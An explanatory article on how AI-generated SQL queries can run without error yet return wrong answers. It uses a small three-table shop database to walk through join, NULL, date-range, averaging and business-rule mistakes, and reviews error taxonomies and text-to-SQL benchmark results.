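# Silent errors in AI-generated database queries: how they arise, how they are caught, and what user feedback teaches the assistant

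## What it means for a database query to run and still be wrong

Text-to-SQL is the task of translating a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL (Structured Query Language), the language used to query most databases. Until recently, anyone who wanted a figure from a company's records had to write SQL or find a colleague who could. Large language models can now write the query. A manager types a question into an assistant and gets a table back, usually without looking at the SQL.

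Such an assistant can fail in a way that everyone notices: the query breaks a rule of the language, the database refuses it, and an error message appears. It can also fail quietly. A silent error is a fault in a query that runs without an error message but does not answer the question asked. (Researchers mostly write "semantic error" for the same thing.)

In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) put 100 questions about a retail database to Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They work for Cube, a company that sells software for defining business measures. One table held a daily count of the stock in each store. Models that had only the layout of the tables frequently added the daily counts together and returned stock levels about a thousand times too high. The queries ran without errors. Rumiantsau and Fokeev describe the results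 as "absurd but not visibly ill-formed", and a reader who doesn't know roughly how much stock the company holds has no reason to doubt them.

### A shop with three tables

A database stores its records in tables. Each row of a table is one record, and each column holds one kind of fact about it. Take a small shop that keeps three tables, the first of which, `customers`, has a single column, `name`, and three rows: Ana, Ben and Cho. The second is `orders`:

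| order_id | customer | amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 100 |
| 2 | Ana | 200 |
| 3 | Ben | 300 |
| 4 | NULL | 50 |

The third is `shipments`:

| shipment_id | order_id |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 2 |
| D | 4 |

Order 2 shipped in two parcels, order 3 has not shipped, and Cho has never ordered anything. Order 4 came from a guest who paid without opening an account.

A key is a column whose value identifies exactly one row. The key in `orders` is `order_id`. The key in `customers` is the customer's name, which works only because the shop is tiny. A real shop would use numbers, since two customers would eventually share a name. Tables refer to each other by repeating keys. Each `customer` value in `orders` points to a row in `customers`, and each `order_id` in `shipments` points to a row in `orders`.

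NULL marks a place where the database holds no value. It is different from zero and from an empty piece of text, and it behaves oddly in comparisons: an ordinary comparison with NULL comes out as "unknown", neither true nor false. This matters for filters. A filter, which SQL writes with the word `WHERE`, keeps the rows for which a condition is true. `WHERE amount > 150` keeps orders 2 and 3, as anyone would expect. `WHERE customer <> 'Ana'`, meaning "customer is not Ana", keeps only Ben's order 3. The guest's order drops out, because the database has no name to compare with Ana's. (There is some sense in this. The guest might have been Ana, too lazy to log in.)

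A join combines rows from two tables wherever they match on some condition, usually a shared key. An inner join returns only the matching pairs. Joining `customers` to `orders` this way gives three rows: Ana with order 1, Ana with order 2, and Ben with order 3. Cho has no order and order 4 has no matching customer, so neither appears. A left join returns every row of the first table at least once and fills the gaps with NULL, so the result includes Cho with an empty order. Order 4 is still missing because `orders` is the second table. PostgreSQL's tutorial page *Joins Between Tables* shows the same effect with weather readings. The city of Hayward has a reading but no entry in the table of cities, so an inner join omits it and a left join includes it with an empty location.

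One row can also match several rows in another table. An inner join of `orders` to `shipments` lists order 2 twice, once per parcel, with the amount of 200 on both lines. This is correct for a packing list, but a sum of the amounts would count the 200 twice.

Finally, grouping gathers all rows that share a value and computes one figure for each group, such as a count or a sum. Grouping `orders` by customer and adding up the amounts gives 300 for Ana, 300 for Ben, and 50 for a third group whose customer is NULL.

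### From a question to a displayed table

Suppose the shop's owner types: "How much has each customer spent?"

The language model behind the assistant can write SQL but has no information about this shop. The software around it therefore first assembles the schema, a description of the database that lists the names of its tables and columns and the keys that connect the tables. Three tables fit easily into a prompt, but a large company may have hundreds, so the software has to select the ones relevant to the question. Researchers call this step schema linking.

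*CodeS* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to do it. CodeS is a family of freely available text-to-SQL models. In the version trained on benchmark questions, a small classifier scores every table and column for relevance and keeps at most six tables with ten columns each. A second component searches the stored values. Given a question about women who opened accounts at the Jesenik branch, it finds "Jesenik" in an unhelpfully named column, `a2`, of the districts table and adds that hint to the prompt. The prompt also includes comments that explain cryptic column names and two sample values from each column, which can show, for example, that the database stores gender as "F" rather than "female".

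For the owner's question the model needs `customers` and `orders`, and it might write this:

```sql
SELECT c.name, SUM(o.amount) AS total
FROM customers c
JOIN orders o ON o.customer = c.name
GROUP BY c.name;
```

The second and third lines pair each customer with that customer's orders (`c` and `o` are abbreviations for the two tables). The last line makes one group per name, and the first line says which columns to return. The database executes the query, and the assistant displays the result:

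| name | total |
|---|---|
| Ana | 300 |
| Ben | 300 |

The result looks fine, and both figures are correct. But the owner asked about each customer, and Cho is missing because `JOIN` on its own means an inner join. With `LEFT JOIN`, Cho would appear, but with a total of NULL rather than zero. The guest's 50 is missing under either version, so someone who adds up the column to get the shop's takings will get 600 instead of 650. How much any of this matters depends on why the owner asked. Leaving Cho out is fine if the owner wants a list of people to thank, but not if the owner wants to find customers who signed up and never bought anything, since Cho is the only one.

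### What a database can reject

Databases check queries before running them. The manual of PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, describes two stages. First, a parser applies fixed grammar rules without looking at what the database contains, and a misspelled `SELCT` fails there. The next stage looks up the names. `SELECT surname FROM customers` is grammatical, but the shop's table has no `surname` column, so the database reports an error. The manual calls this second stage "semantic interpretation", by which it means working out which table or function a name refers to. A query can pass this stage and still contain a semantic error in the researchers' sense. A few faults show up only during execution, for instance when part of a query returns several values where SQL allows one.

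A query that passes these checks runs. In this case, the SQL is a sensible request for the totals of customers who have ordered something. The database receives only that SQL, not the owner's sentence, so it cannot check whether the two match.

Most database systems will run a query even if it makes no sense on any reading. Brass and Goldberg (2005), in *Semantic Errors in SQL Queries*, tried a query for employees whose job is clerk and whose job is also manager. No row can satisfy both conditions, yet the Oracle and DB2 systems of the day ran it without a warning and returned an empty table. Brass and Goldberg had seen such contradictions while marking student exams, where 10 of 70 students wrote one in a single exercise. They proposed a tool to check for errors of this sort, which can be detected without knowing the task. Such errors appeared in 18% of the exam solutions they analyzed.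 Another 10% contained an error that a marker could spot only by knowing the task, so a tool that looks at the query alone would not find it. People were therefore making plenty of silent errors before AI assistants existed.

A course page, Stanford CS145's *LLMs and SQL*, shows how two valid queries for the same request can return very different results. The request is for users who don't listen to Taylor Swift, in a toy music database with four users. One query looks for users who have played a song by another artist, or no song at all. It returns all four, including Mickey, who played two Taylor Swift songs and then one by the Beatles. The other query looks for users who have never played a Taylor Swift song and returns only Pluto. The course page attributes the difference to the ambiguity of English. That seems too generous to the first query, since few people would say Mickey doesn't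 listen to Taylor Swift, but nothing in the database shows which reading is right.

### Wrong today, or right by luck

Brass and Goldberg's definition of a semantic error covers a legal query that "does not or not always" produce the intended result. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 2,018 question-and-query pairs for testing error detection, puts the "not always" cases in a separate category.

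In the plainer case, the result is already wrong when the query runs. In one example, the request was for students who have no friends, but the model wrote `INTERSECT` (rows that appear in both of two lists) where it needed `EXCEPT` (rows in the first list but not in the second). The query returned the students who do have friends.

In the other case, the result is right, but only for the data the database happens to hold. The shop's inner join gave a complete answer while every customer had an order and every order had a customer. After Cho registered and the guest checked out, the same query left out both new rows. Similarly, if the owner asks for orders of 150 or more and the model writes `amount > 150`, the query correctly returns orders 2 and 3 today, but it will miss any future order of exactly 150.

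Checking the answer can't reveal this kind of error, even if someone checks it by hand against every record, because the answer is right even though the query is wrong. The error hardly matters if someone asks the question only once, but it matters a good deal if they save the query and run it every Monday.

### Gold queries and execution accuracy

Researchers use text-to-SQL benchmarks to measure how often models get this wrong. A benchmark pairs each question about a database with a gold query, the SQL that the benchmark's annotators wrote as the correct answer.

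Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, spell out what an ideal comparison would be. Write q(w) for the result of a generated query q on a database w, and g(w) for the result of the gold query. Then q is correct if q(w) = g(w) for every possible database w with the same tables and columns. Unfortunately no algorithm can decide this for all SQL queries. Comparing the text of the two queries is no substitute either, as there are many ways to write the same request. Benchmarks therefore usually settle for running both queries on one database and comparing what comes back. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as the gold query on the benchmark's database:

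execution accuracy = (questions where q(w) = g(w) on that one database) / (all questions)

Checking a query's result on test data catches a wrong result, but it also passes a flawed query that returns the right result by chance. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a query that omits the condition "salary above 50,000" and passes because every relevant employee in the test data earns more than that.

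A wrong query can return the right result by chance. To measure how often this happens, Zhong and colleagues took the gold queries of Spider, a benchmark from 2018, and made an average of 94 slightly altered versions of each, for example by changing "at least 34" to "more than 34". Comparing results on a single database failed to distinguish about 5% of the altered queries from the originals, whereas a search through 1,000 randomly filled databases exposed more than 99%. These mistakes were artificial, but Li and colleagues' results for CodeS suggest a similar rate for real ones. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.4% on Spider by execution accuracy, but 80.3% when its queries had to match the gold query on several differently filled databases, so roughly one question in twenty had passed by luck. Such coincidences are less likely on BIRD, a later and harder benchmark, because its databases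 average about 549,000 rows each, compared with about 2,000 in Spider.

Under execution accuracy, an acceptable query can also count as a failure. A model asked for a paper's abstract may return the title as well. The query then fails because its results differ from those of the gold query, though Li and colleagues point out that a human judge would accept it. Annotators also make mistakes, so some gold queries are wrong.

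Outside a benchmark, the measure is unavailable because, as *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out, nobody has written a gold query for the question a user has just typed. *TAHOE* (2026), which presents a system that learns from its past mistakes, makes the same point. The database itself exposes a syntax error, but detecting a semantic error requires a known correct answer or a human check.

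Liu and colleagues examined the errors that the model CodeS made on two benchmarks. They found that 168 of 170 errors on Spider and 658 of 667 on BIRD were semantic, meaning that the query ran but returned the wrong result.

These counts are dated, because CodeS is from early 2024, its largest version has 15 billion parameters, and much stronger models have since replaced it. The counts are also shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often an answer is wrong. They aren't comparable with every other figure for "semantic errors", because definitions differ. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) puts the semantic share at 36.1% on BIRD and 17.7% on Spider, but it counts only misreadings of the question or the schema as semantic.

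The way CodeS selects queries may also explain why so few of its errors were visible. In the set-up that Li and colleagues describe, the model writes four candidate queries and the software returns the first one that runs. If Liu and colleagues used the same set-up, the software had discarded most queries that would have caused an error message before anyone counted the errors. In any system that discards or repairs queries that fail to run, nearly all the remaining errors will be silent, however good or bad the model is.

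Newer assistants also write queries that run but are wrong. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) tested thirteen models on questions about ALeRCE, a database of objects in the night sky. When a query failed, the software sent the error back to the model and requested one correction. With Claude Opus 4.6, most failures were queries that ran past the two-minute limit, and some of those still failed after the retry. The retry fixed all the other failures except one, a reference to a column that did not exist. It corrected none of the semantic errors, because a query that runs does not trigger a retry.

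## The mistakes that change an answer without causing an error

Liu and colleagues used 31 labels to sort the silent errors in NL2SQL-BUGs, grouped into nine categories that mostly follow the parts of a SQL query. The number after each category shows how many labels it has.

| Part of the query at fault | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Columns (3) | a wrong column, an unnecessary one, or a missing one |
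| Tables (5) | a wrong table, an unnecessary one, or a missing one; a join on the wrong columns; the wrong type of join |
| Values (2) | a value that the database spells differently; a date or number in the wrong format |
| Operators (2) | a wrong comparison, such as `>` for `>=`; a wrong `AND`, `OR` or `NOT` |
| Conditions (4) | a condition from the question that is missing or wrong; a condition nobody asked for; a missing condition that the question only implies |
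| Functions (7) | misuse of the functions for totals and averages, calculations across neighboring rows, dates, type conversion, arithmetic, text, or if-then choices |
| Clauses (2) | a missing or unnecessary instruction to group, to sort, or to filter groups |
| Subqueries (3) | a missing query-within-a-query, an unsuitable one, or a query that is only a fragment of the one required |
| Other (3) | repeated rows wrongly kept or removed; sorting in the wrong direction; a query so far off that it needs rewriting |

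The collection has 1,019 correct and 999 wrong queries, written by CodeS and other text-to-SQL systems for questions from BIRD. Two doctoral students independently labeled the wrong queries, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (0 is agreement no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). A query can have several labels. The most common mistakes were wrong columns and tables, followed by wrong conditions and values.

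The systems date from 2024 or earlier, but later models seem to make similar mistakes. *UniQL* (2026), a benchmark covering several SQL dialects, classified the failures of the best model it tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In most dialects, the main mistakes were wrong values and filters, and wrong tables and columns. The overall structure of the query was often plausible.

### What someone must know to notice

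Liu and colleagues' categories identify the part of a query that needs repair, but not the knowledge someone would need to notice the fault, which matters more for catching it.

*Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* reports on about 840 hours of work analyzing 4,602 wrong queries from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. It groups the errors partly by what a checker needs to detect them. Some are visible in the query alone, as when a query divided one whole number by another and the database dropped the fraction, returning 1 instead of 1.416. Others, such as averaging a column of ID numbers, become visible when the checker also has the schema. For a larger group, the checker needs the user's question as well. More than a third of the errors fitted none of the types because the queries needed a complete rewrite.

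Sometimes the question doesn't give the assistant enough information to write the correct query. For example, a shop's owner may know that its sales figures leave out refunded orders, but the question "How much did we sell?" doesn't mention this, and the list of tables and columns probably doesn't either.

It helps to separate errors of logic from errors of meaning. A careful reader from outside the organization can find an error of logic by comparing the query with the schema and the plain wording of the question, and often the schema alone is enough. Only someone who knows the organization or has its rules in writing can find an error of meaning.

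*GRIPS* (2026) classifies these errors differently, separating queries that use the wrong column, value, filter or join from queries that find the right data but compute the wrong thing. This distinction is useful for improving a model but less useful for catching errors, because it puts a join that the schema rules out in the same class as a missed refund rule that only the accountant knows.

### Joins that drop rows and repeat them

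The owner of the three-table shop asks, "What is the total value of our orders?" The answer is 650, and the `orders` table is all the query needs. But models often add tables that a question doesn't call for, a habit that Liu and colleagues found particularly frequent. Suppose the model brings in `shipments`:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) AS total
FROM orders o
JOIN shipments s ON s.order_id = o.order_id;
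```

The result is 550. Before adding anything up, the database builds this list:

| order_id | amount | shipment_id |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | A |
| 2 | 200 | B |
| 2 | 200 | C |
| 4 | 50 | D |

The total omits the 300 from order 3, which hasn't shipped, and counts the 200 from order 2 once per parcel. These errors partly cancel, so the total is only 100 too low. The owner sees a number of about the right size, and nothing on the screen shows which rows went into it.

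Someone who notices that order 3 is missing may change `JOIN` to `LEFT JOIN`. This correctly restores the missing 300 but leaves the row duplication in place, so the total becomes 850, twice as far from the correct total of 650 as before. Another tempting repair is `SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)`, which adds each different amount once. With the left join, this returns 650, but only because no two orders in the shop have the same amount.

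A checker doesn't need to see any data to find this risk. *Grain Theory* (2026), which treats it mathematically, starts from the grain of a table, meaning the columns that together identify one row. Write G(A) and G(B) for the grains of two tables and J for the columns that join them. In the paper's example the grain of the joined table is

G(result) = G(A) ∪ (G(B) − J)

One table records sales by customer, channel and date, and another records them by customer, product and date. If a query joins the tables on customer and date, each row of the result represents one combination of customer, date, channel and product. Neither table is that detailed, so rows from both can repeat. A customer who used three channels and bought two products on one day would have six rows in the result.

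*Grain Theory* describes the effect as inflating every aggregate, which is a little too strong. Repeating rows inflates sums and counts but doesn't change a maximum. The keys also show only that rows can repeat. The left join returned the correct total until the shop first split an order into two parcels.

A join can also connect columns that have nothing to do with each other. *SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for detecting and correcting such errors, gives an example from the question about women with accounts at the Jesenik branch. The correct answer is 26, but a generated query returned 0 because it searched for "jesenik" in lower case and for "Female" where the database has "F". With both values corrected, it would still return 23, because it matched client numbers to account numbers. Both are ordinary numbers, so the database found plenty of matches.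 Correcting only the two values would make the remaining error harder to notice, since most people would be suspicious of a count of zero but not of 23.

The schema doesn't always rule out the wrong join so clearly. In the same banking database, clients and accounts both have a `district_id`, and a model joined them on that column, though a separate table records which client holds which account. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) warns that mistakes in choosing between valid join paths often lead to "executable SQL and plausible numbers".

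### An empty result that looks like good news

Next the owner wants to know which customers have never ordered anything. The answer is Cho. A model might write:

```sql
SELECT name
FROM customers
WHERE name NOT IN (SELECT customer FROM orders);
```

This reads almost like the English sentence, and it returns no rows at all. The part in parentheses produces the list Ana, Ana, Ben, NULL. A contributor to a mailing-list thread with the exasperated title Postgres Pro's *Select .... where id not in (....) returns 0 incorrectly* explains that `NOT IN` is shorthand for a chain of comparisons. For Cho, the chain is:

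`'Cho' <> 'Ana' AND 'Cho' <> 'Ana' AND 'Cho' <> 'Ben' AND 'Cho' <> NULL`

The first three comparisons are true, but the one with NULL is unknown. That makes the whole chain unknown, so the query leaves Cho out. Even if the shop had ten thousand customers without orders, the result would still be empty because one guest didn't open an account. The database is following the SQL standard. Curated SQL's *Postgres NULLs and NOT IN* quotes Radim Marek, who describes the effect as "zero rows where you expected hundreds".

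The owner would take an empty table to mean that every customer has bought something, which is believable. A handbook chapter from the publisher Manning recommends `NOT EXISTS`, which checks whether each customer has a matching order and so finds Cho.

`NOT IN` is safe when the schema forbids NULL in the column. Stanford CS145 uses it to find people who have never played Taylor Swift, and notes that the user column can't be NULL. A reader who has the schema can therefore check whether a `NOT IN` is safe.

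A wrong column name can produce the opposite result. Suppose the owner asks which customers have ordered, and the model writes:

```sql
SELECT name
FROM customers
WHERE name IN (SELECT name FROM orders);
```

The query runs without an error even though the `orders` table has no column `name`, because a subquery may refer to the tables of the query around it. The database doesn't find `name` in `orders`, so it uses the one in `customers` and compares each customer's name with itself. The result is Ana, Ben and Cho. To notice the mistake, the owner would have to remember that Cho never bought anything. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing* records a real case in which a made-up column in an inner query matched a column of an outer table, so the condition was always true.

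### Averages and ties

"What is our average order value?" The four orders add up to 650, so the average is 162.50. A model could instead compute an average for each customer and then average those:

```sql
SELECT AVG(customer_average)
FROM (SELECT AVG(o.amount) AS customer_average
      FROM customers c
      JOIN orders o ON o.customer = c.name
      GROUP BY c.name) AS per_customer;
```

The result is 225, halfway between the 150 average of Ana's two orders and Ben's only order of 300. Part of the excess comes from the join, which leaves out the guest's small order; the other three orders average 200. The rest comes from giving Ben's single order as much weight as Ana's two together. The figure looks plausible because it lies well between the smallest order and the largest. It also correctly answers a different question: how much does the typical named customer spend per order? "Average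 order value" would be a fair heading for either figure.

A query can also get a percentage wrong without causing an error. *Testing Conversational Data Agents with Semantic Contract Gating* (Daily AI in Testing Briefing, 2026), a practitioners' list of common faults, includes averaging daily ratios instead of dividing the overall totals, which gives a quiet Monday as much weight as a busy Saturday.

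To prevent row duplication, some reporting tools average the rows of a table before joining it, so that each record matches only one row. *Aggregation Consistency Errors in Semantic Layers and How to Avoid Them* (2023) points out that over several joins this method makes the mistake of averaging averages, and that tools that use it therefore support only a single join.

Once a system gets table and column names right, its most common mistake may be grouping or totaling data at the wrong level. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes a system for Oracle databases that gives the model the live schema, which almost eliminates invented names. The system still produced 174 queries that ran but returned the wrong result. By the paper's estimate, 60–70% of those grouped or totaled the data at the wrong level, 15–20% had a faulty join, and 15–20% dropped or reversed a filter.

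Mishandling ties is a smaller mistake. If the owner asks who has spent the most, a model will often sort customers by total and add `LIMIT 1`, which returns only the first row. Ana and Ben have each spent 300, but the query returns only one of them, and the database determines which. The owner may not notice, because someone who asks "who" expects a single name. *TAHOE* uses a `LIMIT 1` that hides ties as its standard example of a semantic error.

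### Filters that keep the wrong rows

Only one of Ana's orders, order 2, was above 150. If the model writes `customer = 'Ana' OR amount > 150`, with `OR` in place of `AND`, the query counts three orders, Ana's two and Ben's one.

The mistake is harder to see when the words are right and only the brackets are missing. Suppose the owner wants the number of orders above 150 from Ana or Ben:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
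FROM orders
WHERE customer = 'Ana' OR customer = 'Ben' AND amount > 150;
```

The answer should be two, but the query returns three. SQL applies `AND` before `OR`, so the limit of 150 applies only to Ben, and Ana's order of 100 is counted. Putting brackets around the two name conditions fixes this. The owner sees only the number 3, and even someone who reads the query may think it matches what the owner asked for.

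*ErrorLLM* (2026) lists the same fault among its error types, using a query about students' math and English scores as the example. People make this mistake too. One of BIRD's gold queries is meant to count patients born after January 1, 1980 with abnormal levels of fibrinogen, a blood-clotting protein. Liu and colleagues flagged the query because it treats the boundary values 150 and 450 as abnormal. It also lacks brackets, so it counts patients of any age whose level is low.

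Filters can fail because of how the database stores a value. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing* describes a query for the fastest racing driver. The database stored speeds as text, which sorts character by character, so "91.610" ranked above "257.320". Dates have the same problem. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a query looks for courses that began after "01/01/23" in a database that writes dates as "2023-01-01". If that column is text, every date in this century counts as later than "01/01/23", because 2 sorts after 0. The filter removes nothing, and the user gets a long list of courses that looks normal.

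Choosing rows seems harder than choosing columns. On medium-difficulty questions about the ALeRCE database, Claude Opus 4.6 made semantic errors much more often in the rows it returned than in the columns, according to *Querying an astronomical database using large language models*.

### The last day of the month

Some mistakes need a fuller table than the shop has had so far. Suppose `orders` also records the amount before tax, the time of the order, and whether the shop has since refunded it:

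| order_id | amount | net_amount | placed_at | status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 2026-01-05 09:10 | paid |
| 2 | 200 | 160 | 2026-01-20 16:45 | refunded |
| 3 | 300 | 240 | 2026-01-31 14:30 | paid |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 2026-02-01 00:00 | paid |

The owner asks for the value of orders placed in January. Orders 1, 2 and 3 add up to 600. The obvious filter is this:

```sql
WHERE placed_at BETWEEN '2026-01-01' AND '2026-01-31'
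```

It gives 300. A date without a time means midnight at the start of that day, so the range ends as January 31 begins and misses Ben's 300 order later that day. Moving the end to February 1 gives 650, because `BETWEEN` includes both of its limits. The guest's order at exactly midnight now counts toward January and will count again in February's report. The tutorial site AlgoMaster recommends a range that includes its start and excludes its end: `placed_at >= '2026-01-01' AND placed_at < '2026-02-01'`. That returns the correct total, 600.

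In this tiny shop the error is half the total. In a shop with steady daily sales, losing one day out of 31 lowers the figure by about 3%, which looks like a slightly slow month.

This mistake is an error of logic, because the column's type and the wording of the question are enough to expose it. The meaning of "last month", however, depends on the company. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, has published an outline of the instructions for the assistant that answers its staff's data questions, which define "last month" as the last complete calendar month, not the past 30 days. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) says that OpenAI's internal assistant may assume the last seven or 30 days if someone asks about business growth without giving dates and doesn't answer a follow-up question. Both conventions are reasonable, and no schema shows which one a particular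 company uses. The date itself can also be ambiguous, since the order, the bill and the payment may fall in different months.

### Rules that are not in the database

The shop refunded order 2. If the owner asks how much the shop has sold, the total is 650 with that order and 450 without it. Leaving out the filter on `status` produces no gap, repeated row or odd value. Someone unfamiliar with the shop will find nothing wrong with the query, because a shop might want to count refunded orders, for example to measure demand.

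Most organizations have several such exclusions. For example, fraudulent accounts and test accounts created by the company's own engineers should not count as customers. In its instructions, Anthropic points the assistant to ready-made filters for standard groups of users and says that filters the assistant writes itself are the main source of wrong answers. Anthropic quotes "You're missing the fraud filter" as one of two typical complaints from users who correct the assistant.

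Similar names can also lead the model to the wrong table or column. In the shop's data, "total sales" could mean the total of `amount`, which is 650, or of `net_amount`, which is 520. Gong and colleagues give the examples of a table with both `gross_sales` and `net_sales`, and a database with both a `dept` and a `department` table. An employee at OpenAI, which has about 70,000 datasets, told Xu and colleagues about the many similar tables there: "Some include logged-out users, some don’t." Whichever table or column the model picks, the result appears under the heading the user asked for.

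Some column mix-ups are obvious to anyone who reads the column names. One BIRD question asks about the teams with the highest "build up play speed", but the gold query sorts by `buildUpPlayDribbling`, even though `buildUpPlaySpeed` is in the same table. Confusing gross and net sales is an error of meaning, because the column names show that there are two options but not which one the question calls for.

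Taken together, these choices mean that a single word can have many correct translations. The shop's "revenue" could be any of the following:

| What the shop counts as revenue | Result |
|---|---|
| all orders | 650 |
| all orders, before tax | 520 |
| orders it has not refunded | 450 |
| orders it has not refunded, before tax | 360 |
| orders it has shipped | 350 |

Each figure comes from flawless SQL. The owner sees only one, labeled "revenue", and has nothing to compare it with unless another report is at hand. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, names "revenue", "active users" and "churn" (the loss of customers) as measures that models compute inconsistently when they lack a definition. Anthropic notes that "active users" doesn't specify which actions count as activity, whether fraudulent accounts are included, or how many days to look back. In Anthropic's view,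 the most common failure of such assistants by far is not matching a term to the correct table, column and definition, though it gives no counts.

The meaning of the data can also change while the query stays the same. Xu and colleagues show their assistant tracing a dip in the use of one ChatGPT feature in December 2025 to a logging fault that began on November 13. The old records undercounted usage from then on. A query on those records would correctly return what they contain, but a manager reading the result would see a decline that never happened.

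An experiment by Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EntSQL*, gives an idea of how much depends on this kind of knowledge. They built a benchmark from one company's real business questions, 96% of which require knowledge that is in neither the question nor the schema. On a sample of 212 questions, they compared human experts with Claude Code, a coding assistant that was running Claude Sonnet 4.6:

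| What they had besides the question and schema | Experts correct | Claude Code correct |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| a long document about the business | 46.2% | 14.6% |
| a short note with the relevant rules | 84.0% | 20.3% |

The experts already knew how to write SQL, so the rise from 33.5% to 84.0% comes from knowing the rules. It probably overstates what ordinary documentation would achieve, because the people who wrote the gold queries also chose the rules for the notes. Claude Code gained much less. Even with the right rules, it failed on four out of five questions, so a definition alone doesn't prevent errors when the query is long and complicated. The gold queries are far longer than the ones shown here. In a separate count of Qwen 3.6 Max's failures, wrong filters made up 54.6%. That figure covers both kinds of error, because the model should have taken some of the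 conditions from the question, while others appear only in the company's document.

### Which checks can find which errors

A program can detect from the query and schema alone that `order_id` may repeat in `shipments`, that `customer` may be NULL, or that a comparison treats numbers as text. A second reader, human or machine, can check the brackets against the owner's sentence. A test database with a guest order and a split shipment would expose several of these faults at once.

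None of this helps with the refund, because a query that counts order 2 is consistent with both the schema and the question. Several models working independently may all count it, so their agreement is weak evidence that the shop counts it too.

Odd-looking results are also an unreliable signal. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing* suggests treating empty results and NULLs as warning signs, because a wrong condition often filters out everything. But a missing exclusion leaves extra rows in, which makes the total somewhat too high.

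Writing down a business rule lets people who didn't already know it catch errors that break it. If the description of the `status` column stated that sales figures exclude refunds, a stranger could spot the missing filter, and a program could test for it. Daily AI in Testing Briefing proposes a check that inspects each generated query for the filters the business requires, but someone has to list those filters first.

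## How often generated queries are silently wrong

The closest thing to an error rate for these assistants is the share of benchmark questions they fail. In a system that discards or repairs queries that won't run, most of the remaining failures are silent. These were the best scores on four sets of questions in 2026:

| Questions | Best score | Failed | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, official leaderboard | 82% | 18% | August |
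| 498 BIRD questions with corrected gold queries | 93% | 7% | August |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 90% | 10% | May |
| LiveSQLBench | 42% | 58% | March |

Models released since then probably do better. But a few months of progress can't explain a range from 7% to 58%. Much of the difference comes from the questions, the gold queries and the help that each benchmark gives the model.

### Where the best systems stand

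The 82% comes from *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which puts 2024 scores at just below 70%. The systems at the top of the leaderboard typically call a model several times per question to select columns and to draft, repair and choose among queries. General-purpose models score lower. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reported about 73% for GPT-5.5 and 71% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini-SQL2, which Google built for this task, led that comparison with 80%, though the comparison was Google's own.

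The 93% comes from a model described in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026). Zhu and Choi started from Kimi K2.6, a freely available model, and trained it on 2,500 BIRD questions that SQL experts had checked and corrected. For each new question, the model writes 16 queries, and the software groups them by result and returns one from the largest group. This method scored 93.0% on the corrected questions, against a human score of 92.96%.

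"Human-level" is a generous description. The humans were data engineers and database students who answered BIRD's original test questions, not the corrected ones, and the model's score differs from theirs by less than one question in 498. The same research group also helped correct both the training questions and the test, so the model may have learned the group's habits, such as how it handles ties and duplicates. Thinking Machines, which sells the training service the researchers used, published the results on its website. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, which had no such training, scored in the mid-80s, so roughly one answer in seven was wrong. Their scores are probably a better guide to how a general-purpose assistant would perform.

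BIRD's questions can also come with hints that an ordinary user wouldn't think to provide. These contain the kind of rule that a schema leaves out, such as the fact that only the owner of an account can take out a loan. In May 2024, an IBM system scored 67.9% with the hints and 57.1% without them, according to an old leaderboard on the benchmark's page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. However, Zhu and Choi found that models trained only on whether their results were right tended to ignore the hints and rely instead on what they had already learned about a term.

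Spider 2.0's databases are more like a large company's. They often have more than 1,000 columns, and some questions need over 100 lines of SQL. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 10.1% of Spider 2.0's tasks, compared with 86.6% on the original Spider, according to XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*. CodeS, which produced many of the errors in NL2SQL-BUGs, scored zero on Spider 2.0-Snow, a 547-question version. By May 2026, the best system had scored 90.3% on it.

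It is hard to tell how much of this rise a company would see on its own database. On the Spider 2.0-Snow leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 26%, 38% or 61% depending on whose software surrounds it. The gap may come from better engineering, or from systems being fitted to the test's 547 questions. XLANG Lab published the expected answers to all of them in December 2024 so that teams could test themselves, and a team that can check its answers as often as it likes will tend to adjust its system to those questions, even unintentionally.

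BIRD Team's *LiveSQLBench* (2025) is designed to prevent this by adding new databases over time and keeping part of each release hidden until the next one. Claude Opus 4.6 led the leaderboard in March 2026, completing 39.4% of 870 tasks when it wrote the SQL directly and 41.6% with OpenHands, software that lets a model explore the database first. The same model scored about 71% on BIRD. The drop comes from harder SQL rather than missing business knowledge, since the benchmark supplies the definitions and its questions are worded to have one meaning.

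Not every failure on LiveSQLBench would mislead someone. Some failed queries may have produced an error message, and a third of the tasks in the first of the two sets behind these scores ask the model to change the database, for example by adding or updating records, rather than answer a question.

### Matches by luck

One BIRD question asks how many cities are in Orange County, Virginia. The gold query uses `COUNT(city)`, which counts rows. `COUNT(DISTINCT city)` counts each city once, which is what the question asks for. No city in Orange County has more than one row, so both queries return the same number and both score as correct.

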